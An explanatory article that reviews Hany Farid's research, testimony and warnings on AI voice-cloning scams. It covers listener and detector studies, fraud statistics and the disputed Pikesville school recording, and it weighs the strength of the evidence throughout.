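# Hany Farid on AI voice cloning: his studies, his warnings and his criticism of the companies

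## How voices are cloned, and the scams Farid warns about

Voice cloning uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person. Until recently a convincing copy took hours of recorded speech, but current software needs only a short clip. Criminals have reportedly used it to pose as relatives in trouble and as company executives. Hany Farid, a computer scientist, has warned about such scams in lectures, interviews, columns and testimony to the US Senate, and argues that the companies selling the software do too little to prevent them.

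Farid works in digital forensics, the study of whether a recording, photograph or video is real. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid* (2013), a faculty page updated in July 2026, also lists misinformation and human perception among his subjects. He earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, spent two years at MIT as a postdoctoral fellow in brain and cognitive sciences, and taught at Dartmouth from 1999 to 2019. He then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he and his students did their research on cloned voices, and returned to Dartmouth in 2026.

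Farid also has a commercial stake in the subject. He co-founded GetReal Security, a company that sells detectors (software that classifies a recording as real or AI-generated). HumanX's *Dr. Hany Farid*, a speaker page for an April 2026 conference, lists him as chief science officer, and GetReal Security (2025) announced his board seat along with a $17.5 million funding round. The company began in 2022 by analysing files, as Farid explained in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, and later added a product that checks the sound and picture of live calls on Zoom, Teams and WebEx. Since June 2023 he has advised the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes content credentials, which are signed information attached to a file about where it came from and how people have changed it. Farid (2025), in *This Month in Generative AI*, a column on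 the initiative's site, lists both content credentials and GetReal's call-checking product among the defences against the scams he describes. That is a reason to compare his estimates of the danger with figures from people who do not sell such defences.

### From a recording to a cloned voice

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the person to be imitated. In a common design, a neural network trained on many people's speech converts this recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the person sounds. Two clips of the same person should produce similar numbers even if the words differ.

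The embedding helps explain why a short clip can be enough. The system has learned from other speakers how to pronounce the language, so the reference recording only has to supply what is particular to the voice being cloned. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* in July 2024, Farid said he was most impressed that a system could clone people whose voices were not in its training data.

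With text-to-speech, the user then types what the voice should say. Farid's column divides the rest of the work into two stages. Software first turns the text into a phonetic and prosodic representation, which specifies the sounds and their intonation, stress and rhythm. A synthesis engine then turns that representation into an audio waveform, typically by first producing a description of the sound's frequencies. This intermediate step saves work because a frequency description needs far fewer values than the 16,000 or more that a raw waveform needs for every second of sound. The speaker embedding is an extra input during synthesis, so the same sentence sounds different for each target.

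Speech-to-speech starts from speech instead of text. Farid describes recording himself saying the words "with all the intonation", which the software then converts into the other person's voice. This could matter for scams because the caller can supply the hesitation or panic himself, rather than leaving most of the delivery to the software as in text-to-speech.

### How much audio a clone needs

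In early spring 2022, three Berkeley master's students, Romit Barua, Gautham Koorma and Sarah Barrington, approached Farid about fake audio. He told them not to worry, because voice cloning "was just not very good" and would stay that way for a while. "I was wrong," he later told UC Berkeley. Within a few months, he said, the technology had become "shockingly good". By May 2023 he was telling an audience about "a startling rise in phone scams", as Talamantez reported for UC Santa Barbara.

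His estimates of the audio required have fallen since. In January 2024, the week a robocall faked President Biden's voice, he said cloning a voice took one to two minutes of speech and a $5-a-month subscription to a cloning service. "There is no barrier to entry," he said in Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*. He put the figure at 30 seconds in a column that July and in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (Farid, 2024), his written testimony for a Senate hearing that November. By October 2025 his estimate was 15 seconds. In a Berkeley lecture in spring 2026, he said that a criminal with no technical skill could impersonate anyone online with a still photograph and a 10-second clip. The New York Times described the lecture in a profile excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026).

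These are an expert's working estimates, and he published no measurements with them. They also don't specify whom the cloned voice could fool. A bank clerk who has met a client twice is easier to fool than the client's wife. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher outside Farid's circle, supports at least the trend toward shorter clips. He wrote in an article carried by the University at Buffalo (2026) that a few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing noise.

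Farid sees good uses for voice cloning. His Senate testimony praises its use by Representative Jennifer Wexton of Virginia, who addressed the House in an AI-generated version of her own voice after progressive supranuclear palsy left her without full use of it. The clone required only a short recording, which also leaves other people vulnerable, because most have 30 seconds of speech somewhere online.

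### The cases he put before the Senate

The same testimony describes three frauds that relied on imitating a voice. In 2019 an impostor used an AI-generated voice to steal $243,000 from a company based in the United Kingdom. In early 2020 a bank in the United Arab Emirates transferred $35 million after a phone call from someone who sounded like a company director the bank manager knew and had done business with. In early 2023 the mother of a teenager answered a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, distressed and saying she had been kidnapped. The scammer demanded $50,000. The mother called her husband in a panic and learned that the girl was safe at home.

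The evidence that these voices were clones is weaker than the retelling makes it seem. Farid states it as fact for the company and the bank, but he does not say who established it or how. In the bank case, he writes only that the synthetic origin of the voice was "later revealed".

His own dates raise a further doubt, because both frauds took place at least two years before the spring in which he told his students that voice cloning was not good enough to worry about. Both accounts could still be true, since a telephone line removes much of the detail that would expose a crude clone, and a criminal may have hours of a company director's recorded speech to work from. But a skilled human mimic would also explain the calls, and nothing in the testimony rules that out.

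Farid words the kidnapping call more carefully ("what sounded like her distressed daughter"). Project Liberty's newsletter *How to protect yourself from AI-generated fraud* (2024) tells what appears to be the same story and names the mother as Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona, who found her 15-year-old's voice unmistakable. Her reaction is good evidence that the voice was convincing but weak evidence of how the caller produced it, because a terrified parent may well mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's. Farid noted in July 2024 that the AI voices he was then testing on listeners contained no yelling, laughing or strong emotion, so those tests cannot show that a voice clone made in 2023 could cry convincingly.

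Other family cases also lack proof that the voice was cloned. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026) told a Senate committee about the earliest case he knew of. In February 2020, a Pennsylvania attorney nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his son and stopped only when the real son telephoned. Ferraro, a lawyer who has worked on deepfakes since 2019, describes the voice as one that the father "believed was" an AI clone. When nobody records a call, a forensic analyst has nothing to examine, and the inquiry usually goes no further than what the victim believed.

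Farid has been impersonated himself. An attorney working with him on a sensitive case received a call that showed Farid's number, and the caller discussed the case in Farid's voice. The attorney grew suspicious and called back, and they agreed on a code word for the rest of the case, a precaution Farid also recommends to families. Farid knows he did not make the call, so the impersonation is not in doubt. He says the voice was cloned but mentions no recording of the call.

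Another company fraud in his testimony is better documented, though it involved video as well as a voice. A finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Ferraro adds that the call included deepfakes of other people too, and that the worker sent $25.6 million in fifteen transactions. He also says the employer, a British multinational, reported the crime to law enforcement.

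Farid's warning holds up better than the weak early cases might suggest. By 2024 anyone with $5 could check whether cloning worked, and reports of scam calls using cloned voices have continued. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, described another one in October 2026. The early cases are still poor evidence of how often criminals use clones.

### What the official figures count

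No US agency publishes a count of frauds that used a cloned voice. The broadest relevant figure comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020, Winters (2026) told the Senate's aging committee in *The AI Deception Machine*. That total covers all impersonation, including text messages from fake delivery firms and toll agencies. Voice cloning may have contributed to the rise, but the total doesn't isolate its effect.

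The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. IC3's AI label covers any use of the technology, from chatbot-written emails to fake celebrity endorsements. It records the tool behind a crime, and a complaint can carry it only in addition to an ordinary crime type such as extortion.

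| Complaints mentioning AI, 2025 | Reported losses | Where a cloned voice could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | Fake endorsements by celebrities or executives |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | Calls asking staff to wire money |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | Calls from a "relative" in distress |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | Disguised voices in online job interviews |

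The calls to families that Farid describes fall under romance and confidence fraud. The FBI calls them "distress" scams, defines them by the use of voice cloning to mimic a loved one, and reports that victims claimed just over $5 million in losses in 2025. This is the closest to an official figure for his kidnapping scenario, and it is well under 1% of all AI-related losses. Fraud against companies is rarer but costs much more per case. The 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI averaged about $224,000 in losses, close to what the British company lost in 2019, although many of them may have involved only a well-written email.

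All these numbers depend on what victims noticed and chose to report. Many never report. Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, cites estimates that true scam losses are 7 to 25 times the reported ones. Others report a fraud without realising that AI played a part, as the FBI acknowledges for investment scams. Victims who have read about voice clones may also make the opposite mistake and blame one for a call that a human actor made.

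Survey estimates are far higher and suffer from the same problem more severely. Ferraro cites a late 2024 survey by Hiya, a call-protection company, which estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call with a cloned voice in the previous 12 months, and that 35% of those people had lost money. If those figures are right, about one in eleven UK residents lost money to a cloned voice within a year. But respondents could not check whether the voices were cloned, so the survey measures how many people think they received such a call.

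## Whether listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one

Unlike the people in Hiya's survey, researchers who run a listening test know which voices are clones, because they made them. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid ran two such tests with 604 listeners recruited online. Sarah Barrington was one of the three students who had approached Farid about fake audio in 2022.

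The voices belonged to 220 native English speakers in the United States, who had recorded themselves reading sentences and answering open questions. To clone each voice, the researchers uploaded two of the speaker's recordings to ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning. They then used text-to-speech to make the clone say the same words as the speaker's recordings. The test clips lasted 5.4 seconds on average, and the longest lasted 53 seconds.

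Farid gave no measurements to support his estimates of how much audio a clone needs, but this study provides some evidence. The researchers don't give the length of the two recordings they uploaded. If both were read sentences, they probably totaled about ten seconds, which was enough to make a clone that fooled many listeners.

### Judging who is speaking

In the identity task, 304 people listened to two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices might be AI-generated. Each listener judged 40 pairs. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person", and the range for the middle half of listeners.

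| Pair of clips | Median "same person" answers | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% | 85.7–100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% | 69.2–100% |
| Two clips of one speaker's clone | 100% | 100% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11.1% | 0–22.2% |
| A real clip and a clone of someone else | 3.6% | 0–16.7% |
| Clones of two different speakers | 0% | 0–20% |

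The median listener judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person 83.3% of the time, but said the same of two different people only 11.1% of the time. A habit of answering "same" therefore doesn't explain the first figure. The researchers tried to make the pairs of different people hard to tell apart by matching each speaker with the closest-sounding other person in the collection. They measured closeness by computer, using speaker embeddings, so some pairs may still have been easy to tell apart by ear.

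Some listeners evidently noticed a difference between the cloned voices and the real ones, even though nobody had given them a reason to suspect AI. When both clips were real and came from one person, 58.6% of listeners answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, only 26.6% did.

### Judging whether a voice is real

Another 300 people did the naturalness task. They heard two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then classified 40 clips one at a time. On average, they correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Guessing would give 50%, and with this many listeners, luck can't plausibly explain either result. Still, 21% of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

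Half of the clips were fake, so overall accuracy works out to about 64%, close to the 65% Farid quoted in the NOVA podcast episode *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*. In his Senate testimony, he gave the accuracy for clones alone, which was 60%. Mistaking real voices for clones matters at least as much to someone answering a phone, because most calls are genuine.

Suppose that 1 call in 100 uses a cloned voice and that people err at the rates in the study. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 are fake, and a listener correctly identifies about 61 of them. The listener also mistakes 32.6% of the 9,900 genuine calls, or about 3,227, for fakes. Of the roughly 3,288 calls judged fake, just under 2% are fake, compared with 1% of all calls.

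The circumstances of a call can make it suspicious before anyone thinks about the voice. If half of all calls that seemed to come from a sobbing relative who needed money at once were fake, 65% of the calls listeners judged fake would be fake, but so would 37% of those they judged real. That error rate is far too high for a parent to rely on a judgment that the call is real.

Both calculations use error rates from people who were listening for fakes. Someone who answers the phone without expecting a fake would probably reject fewer genuine callers and miss more clones.

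### Longer clips, unscripted speech and the cues people used

Listeners in the naturalness task were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. The "scripted" label in the paper's regression table is probably reversed. That row has a positive coefficient for accuracy, but according to the paper's text, listeners judged unscripted clips more accurately, and a follow-up supports this.

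Both effects have plausible explanations. A longer clip gives the software more chances to make a mistake, and Farid told Scientific American in January 2024 that AI generation tended to work better on short snippets. In the unscripted clips, the real speakers were thinking aloud, while the clones were generated from transcripts. The study did not test speech-to-speech cloning, in which the hesitations would be real.

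Unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so it was hard to tell whether the length or the lack of a script helped listeners. The researchers therefore played 25 new clips, including longer scripted ones and shorter unscripted ones, to 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech, 76.7% for unscripted speech and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. Accuracy also rose somewhat with length (a correlation of 0.245). But when the researchers put length and scripting into one statistical model, neither effect was significant.

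The follow-up is weak in other ways too. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) posted a preprint of the study under the same title. It gives the same three medians but reports no significant effect of scripting (p = 0.125), whereas the journal version reports p = 0.001. The p-value reported for length, below 0.001, is also puzzling, because the researchers describe averaging accuracy for each clip, and a correlation of 0.245 across 25 clips could easily arise by chance. They call their conclusion provisional and say a larger set of clips would be needed to confirm it.

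In the identity task, listeners answered "same" more often when the clips were longer. Some of those extra "same" answers were correct, because the analysis pooled pairs of real clips with pairs that included a clone. But the analysis gives no sign that hearing more of a clone made people doubt who was speaking.

When asked how they had told real voices from fakes, listeners most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise. The most accurate fifth relied mainly on inflection and used the pace of speech more than the least accurate fifth did. The least accurate fifth named breathing as often as inflection. Six real clips were correctly identified by everyone who heard them. These clips contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah".

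Across all the clips, though, background noise had no significant effect on accuracy. Barrington and her co-authors advise people to ignore it because it varies so much on phone calls. Farid relied on it himself for the podcast. He had cloned his voice from about three minutes of speech and brought the presenter one fake clip and two real ones. When he played all three on the way to the studio, he wasn't sure which was fake until he noticed that one had more reverb. That method is reasonable for someone with three clips to compare, but a person answering a call has only one.

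*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech.

### How far the title's claim holds

"Poorly equipped" fairly describes people who have to judge a stranger's voice from a few seconds of sound. The test favoured the listeners in several ways. They gave the voices their full attention and heard clean recordings rather than a phone line, and those in the naturalness task knew that some voices were fake. Barrington and her colleagues expect people to do worse in real life, where they may pay less attention.

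The claim is harder to extend to the family calls that Farid warns about. None of the listeners knew the speakers. In the identity task they compared two short clips, whereas a mother would compare the caller's voice with one she has known for years. She might notice a wrong turn of phrase that a stranger would miss, or she might be too frightened to notice anything. The study therefore doesn't show that a clone would fool her 80% of the time, but people could easily assume it does because Farid gave the figure in his testimony without this limit.

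A planned British study, announced in August 2026, should get a little closer to that situation. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) describes a test in which members of the public will compare real recordings of the actor with a clone that ElevenLabs made under licence. Many listeners will know Caine's voice well, though not as well as they would know their own daughter's.

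All the clones in the Berkeley study were made with 2024 software from one company, ElevenLabs. A cheaper product might have fooled fewer people, and a newer one would probably fool more. In the preprint, Barrington and colleagues thank ElevenLabs for access to its cloning service and disclose Farid's role at GetReal and a gift from YouTube. A finding that people struggle to tell clones from real voices is good publicity for ElevenLabs and also helps GetReal, which sells detectors. The researchers have published the audio and the anonymised answers, so others can check the result.

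### Earlier and later tests

Listeners did better in earlier studies, with accuracies of 70 to 80%. At University College London, Mai and colleagues played AI-generated speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people. According to The Decoder's *Deepfake speech is getting too good, fooling a quarter of listeners*, the participants identified 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples first improved their accuracy by only 3.84% on average. Barrington and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% for that study, and cite 73% and 80% from two other studies.

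The older studies used less advanced software than ElevenLabs, but they also differed in their speakers, sentences and listeners. The London team, for example, used one speaker per language. The fall from 80% to 64% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the technology improved.

In a later study, listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether AI voices sound more human than real ones, as some AI-generated faces look more human than photographs of real people. They played 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones of the same people to 50 UK residents, who judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. In a second experiment, with 50 new listeners who also heard AI voices that imitated nobody in particular, the figures were 72% and 70%. That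 works out to an overall accuracy on real voices and clones of about 52% in the first experiment and 51% in the second.

The way the clips were prepared explains part of the gap between these results and the 64% at Berkeley. Lavan's team gave the software about four minutes of speech per person and remade clips that had audible faults. They also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and the cloned recordings, which took away some cues that listeners might have used. The results therefore apply best to a message that a criminal has time to polish, such as a voicemail, and less well to a live call, where nobody cleans up the sound beforehand.

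The AI voices that were not cloned from a particular person were much less convincing, and listeners called only about 40% of them human. The headline of Queen Mary University of London's press release, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is therefore too broad.

Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the fakes were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made people second-guess themselves. If the same happens outside the laboratory, better clones will lead people to distrust more genuine callers, increasing the number of false alarms in the worked example.

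### Advice for people who receive calls

Farid's main advice to families is to agree on a code word and ask for it when a call is alarming. This does not require them to tell a cloned voice from a real one. He and his wife have a code word. He said in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* that "right now there is no other obvious way" to know who is calling. PC Gamer's *FBI recommends coming up with a secret word or phrase* reported that the FBI gives similar advice. A marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed in October 2026 also recommends a secret word or phrase.

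A code word works equally well against a poor clone and a perfect one, but people have to remember it and keep it secret. Farid suggests that couples quiz each other now and then, because a word they rarely need is easy to forget. When one of the magazine's editors proposed a secret question to her family, a relative posted the answer in the group chat. Panic is a bigger problem, and Farid says the method depends on people having "the clarity of mind to remember to ask". Jennifer DeStefano, the mother in the kidnapping case, told the Senate that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are.

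His other advice is to hang up and call the person back. This needs no preparation, and it also works against a human mimic.

Farid offers much less on how to recognise a clone by ear. The section on protecting yourself in his October 2025 column gives no listening tips. He has not dismissed such tips altogether, since the description of Marketplace's 2026 radio interview with him, *Why audio deepfakes are so hard to spot*, advertises "some tips to help you spot voice clones".

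In a paper Farid co-wrote, Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, for example by asking open-ended questions, because listeners did better on longer and unscripted clips. The idea is plausible, but they tested listeners on recordings, not conversations, and the follow-up that supports it is the weakest part of the study. A caller using speech-to-speech cloning could answer in his own words, with natural pauses. A longer call also gives him more time to frighten the victim.

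Asking about private matters is not a safe test either, because the impostor who called Farid's attorney could already discuss their confidential case. A second phone call exposed that impostor, as it did the ones who targeted DeStefano and the Pennsylvania father.

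## Whether software can tell, and the disputed Maryland school recording

Farid and the three students who had approached him about fake audio built detectors before they tested listeners. In *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), Barrington, Barua and colleagues reported that their best detector made almost no mistakes. The clones came from software that is now more than three years old, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's cloned voices. But the study still shows how detectors work and why a near-perfect laboratory score may not carry over to a real call.

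### What the detectors measured

Most of the tests used a single voice, that of Linda Johnson, whose readings from non-fiction books make up LJSpeech, a public collection of 13,100 short clips. The researchers cloned her voice with two commercial text-to-speech services, ElevenLabs and Uberduck, and had each clone repeat her sentences. They also used WaveFake, a collection that includes Johnson's recordings run through seven vocoders, programs that perform only the last step of speech generation, producing the waveform.

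The researchers then compared three ways of reducing each clip to a set of numbers. The simplest used six measures they designed by hand after looking at waveforms. Four describe pauses: how many there are, their average length, how much that length varies, and how much of the clip they fill. The other two describe the average loudness and how quickly the loudness changes. In a second collection, with many speakers, pauses filled 27% of the average real clip and 14% of the average synthetic one. But silence before or after the sentence could count as a pause, so part of that difference may reflect how tightly the clips were trimmed.

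For the spectral features, the researchers ran openSMILE, an audio-analysis program that computes 6,373 statistics for each clip, and kept the 20 most useful. The remaining method used a speaker embedding of 192 numbers from TitaNet, a neural network that Nvidia trained to recognise speakers. Such an embedding evidently picks up traces of synthesis as well as the speaker's identity.

The researchers fed each set of numbers into a simple classifier, which they trained on 60% of the clips to separate real from fake. They used another 20% to adjust it and the last 20% to test it. One version, a linear classifier, multiplied each number by a weight and added the results. The other, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees.

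### Accuracy against interpretability

A detector gives each clip a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a clip counts as fake. A strict setting catches more fakes but also rejects more real voices. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the detector passes fakes as often as it rejects real voices. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. The linear classifier had these equal error rates on Johnson's voice:

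| Features | ElevenLabs | Uberduck | WaveFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding (192 numbers) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Spectral (20 numbers) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 19.7% |
| Hand-made (6 numbers) | 24.9% | 47.2% | 48.5% |

The hand-made measures are the easiest to explain, since nobody can say what any given number in an embedding means. An expert can tell a jury that a recording has half as many pauses as normal speech, and the jury can listen for itself. But these measures barely beat guessing on two of the three sources, WaveFake and Uberduck. They probably failed on WaveFake because a vocoder keeps the timing of the original recording, including the pauses. The poor result on Uberduck is more worrying, because it suggests that the shortage of pauses was specific to ElevenLabs' software in 2023 and not a general property of cloned speech.

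The researchers also tested whether someone could hide the traces. They added noise to a quarter of the clips, compressed another quarter, did both to a third quarter and left the rest unaltered. The embedding's equal error rate rose by 7.5 percentage points with the linear classifier and by 6.9 with the random forest. Since a quarter of the clips were unaltered, the rise among the others was probably closer to ten points. The researchers did not test clips sent over a telephone line, which removes most of the higher frequencies and may be a harder test.

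ElevenLabs had recently released its own detector. It made no mistakes on 50 real clips and 50 ElevenLabs clips, all with added noise and compression, while the Berkeley detector averaged 95.8% on clips altered in a similar way. But the ElevenLabs detector did not identify fakes from Uberduck or WaveFake. A negative result therefore means that ElevenLabs probably didn't make the clip, but the voice could still be fake.

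### No generator was new to the detector

Barrington and colleagues tested every detector on fakes from the same sources that had supplied its training examples. Their tests therefore don't support their suggestion that detectors can generalise to new ways of generating speech with some loss of accuracy. The researchers could have trained a detector on ElevenLabs and Uberduck and tested it on WaveFake, but they report no such test. They do show that one detector can cover several known sources with little loss of accuracy. When trained and tested on all three, the linear classifier with the embedding had an equal error rate of 3.6%, hardly worse than on WaveFake alone.

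A further experiment was meant to show that the detector had not just learned one speaker's habits. It compared real recordings from a collection of 462 American speakers with ElevenLabs audio, and the embedding again had an equal error rate of 0.0%. The researchers concluded that their features capture traces of synthesis regardless of who is speaking. But the fake clips used only 11 voices, nine built into ElevenLabs and two cloned from Presidents Biden and Obama, and the researchers do not mention keeping any of them out of the training data. A network built to recognise speakers could therefore have scored perfectly by learning those 11 voices, without detecting any traces of synthesis.

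The paper itself cites a warning about generalisation from Nicolas Müller and colleagues. They had tested a detector whose equal error rate rose from 3.2% on a standard laboratory collection to 33.9% on clips of public figures from social media and video sites.

The usual remedy is to test a detector on a different collection from the one it learned from, but this can also mislead. In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) examined 39 collections and found that many reuse the same real recordings, with LJSpeech among the most common sources. A detector may then do well on a second collection because it has already learned the quirks of recordings that both collections share.

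### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Farid gives a much lower accuracy figure for real use than the 2023 study does. At the Senate hearing in November 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), he said to expect 90 to 95% "on a good day" for audio and video that arrive by phone or on social media, "so you're going to misfire."

Later tests suggest that this was fair for the best commercial products and far too generous for free ones. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes a detector, summarises several of them. On a collection of audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial detectors was 89% accurate. Open-source detectors lost about 48% of their score on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a drop that would reduce even a perfect detector to about chance. Eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40 to 50% on social-media fakes in 14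 languages. When researchers played speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, detectors that had not been trained for this had equal error rates of 38 to 56%.

Neural Defend benefits when free detectors perform badly, but academic papers also report problems with detectors. *AUDETER* (2025) describes leading detectors as unreliable on speech from generators they were not trained on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) adds that the standard test collections lacked fakes from the newest generators of 2024 and 2025, so detectors may be even worse than their poor results suggest. It also points out that most detectors need a complete recording, whereas someone on a call needs an answer while the caller is still talking.

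Staněk and colleagues cite evidence that detectors also do worse in languages that were not in their training data. When a senator asked about Spanish, Farid gave the same range of 90 to 95% as for English and said that many of his group's methods ignore the language, but he cited no tests.

Even a detector with 95% accuracy, Farid's upper figure, would raise mostly false alarms if a phone company used it to screen every call. Suppose again that 1 call in 100 uses a cloned voice, and that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake voices. Out of 10,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine calls, so only about 16% of its alarms would be right. At 90% accuracy, the share falls to about 8%. Both shares are still much higher than the just under 2% for listeners in the earlier example. But even at 95% accuracy, blocking every flagged call would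 cut off about five genuine callers for each fake.

A detector is more useful when there is already a reason for doubt. If half the clips it examines are fake, 95% of the clips it flags are fake. Farid told the senators that his field is good at this slower analysis: "If you give us enough time, we'll figure it out." He also said social media posts have a half-life of 30 to 60 seconds, which is too short for that analysis.

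He was blunter about publicly available detectors. When Scientific American asked him in January 2024 whether any were good enough, he said, "None that are reliable enough. I wouldn't use them," and added that he could count on one hand the laboratories able to do the job reliably. Taken literally, this includes the code his own group had released with the 2023 study. Farid also has a commercial interest in this view, as co-founder of a company that sells detection, but later evidence supports it. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63% on recent voice clones, and that one of them labelled every clip as fake.

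### The Pikesville recording

Farid gave that interview because of a dispute over a recording. On 16 January 2024, someone emailed it to teachers at Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. In it, a voice that sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, made racist and antisemitic remarks. By the next day the clip was spreading on social media. The school system removed Eiswert from his post, he received threats, and police guarded his home. He said from the beginning that the recording was fake.

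Farid told the television station WJZ that nobody could call the recording authentic, "and that's not to say that it's fake", as Boing Boing (2024) quoted him. He told Scientific American that it was "likely—but not certain" to be AI-generated. His group's detector had classified it as AI. He had also examined the recording's spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time, and found signs of splicing at five points. The splicing could mean that somebody had generated several short clips and joined them, but he noted that a person might also cut a genuine recording to shorten it or to protect someone's identity.

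Other specialists were more confident, but they did not agree. In March, The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reported that Siwei Lyu's laboratory had run the clip through five detectors and that Reality Defender, a detection company, had also analysed it. Lyu works at a different university from Farid but is not fully independent of him, since the two co-wrote a paper on detecting AI speech in 2019. Pindrop, another detection company, later published an analysis by Rahul Sood, its chief product officer. The prosecution's expert was Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* describes his findings from the court record.

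| Analyst | Was the voice AI-generated? | Signs of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | Likely, but not certain | Splices at five points |
| Lyu | Yes: four detectors 99% sure, one 74% | Different pieces put together |
| Reality Defender | Almost certainly | Sudden, very short silences |
| Pindrop | No, with 97% confidence | Six silent gaps of about a tenth of a second |
| Grigoras | Could not say | Six major breaks in the signal |

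Everyone found signs of editing, but the detectors disagreed about AI. Four of Lyu's gave one answer with 99% confidence, and Pindrop's gave the opposite answer with 97% confidence. These percentages describe how a detector performs on recordings like those its makers used to calibrate it, not the odds that it is right about an unusual clip, which this one may well have been. Reality Defender thought someone had played AI speech through a speaker and recorded it on another device. Re-recording is one of the conditions that later defeated detectors in tests. Grigoras testified that someone had added background noise afterwards, which could hide the small details that reveal AI or editing.

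Pindrop also compared the clip with a speech that Eiswert gave in 2018 and found a 99% likelihood that the voice was the same. Sood treats this as a sign that the audio was the principal's real voice. It is weak evidence, because a good clone is also meant to sound like him, and most listeners in the Berkeley study mistook clones for the real speaker. To its credit, Pindrop published its reasoning in more detail than the others and invited specialists to explain why it might be wrong.

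### What the police and the court established

On 25 April 2024, police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, who had clashed with Eiswert over his work. The police chief, Robert McCullough, announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic" and said that AI had generated it (Michigan Public, 2024). Farid had been more cautious, telling police that "multiple recordings were spliced together", according to court records described in *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal's voice* (Finley, 2024). He told the Associated Press that he had not confirmed the clip was entirely AI-generated and that questions remained about how it was made.

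According to the same records, Grigoras found traces of AI-generated content, and prosecutors repeated this a year later. But according to Berman, Grigoras wrote in his report that the audio "contains no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". Grigoras may have given police a different opinion earlier. Berman quotes the report directly and used an audio record of the hearing, so his account is the better guide to what Grigoras told the court.

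Grigoras's strongest evidence was that the voice spoke for 44 seconds without taking a breath, while an adult normally breathes every three to five seconds. From this and the breaks in the signal, he concluded that the clip was not an original recording, and that someone had either edited AI speech or edited real speech by hand. Editing by hand would have taken a vast amount of source material and a lot of time, so AI was more plausible but not proven. The judge admitted the report and considered it the jury's job to decide between the two methods.

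The best evidence that Darien had cloned the voice came from his phone, which detectives needed nine months to unlock. Prosecutors said in court that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023 (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *'Life will never be the same'*). He had also uploaded a file named "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his Gmail account. Darien could have spliced together words from a real conversation, but that would not explain the subscription. Pindrop's conclusion was therefore very probably wrong, and Farid's "likely" was right. Neither seems to have published a new analysis since the phone evidence came out.

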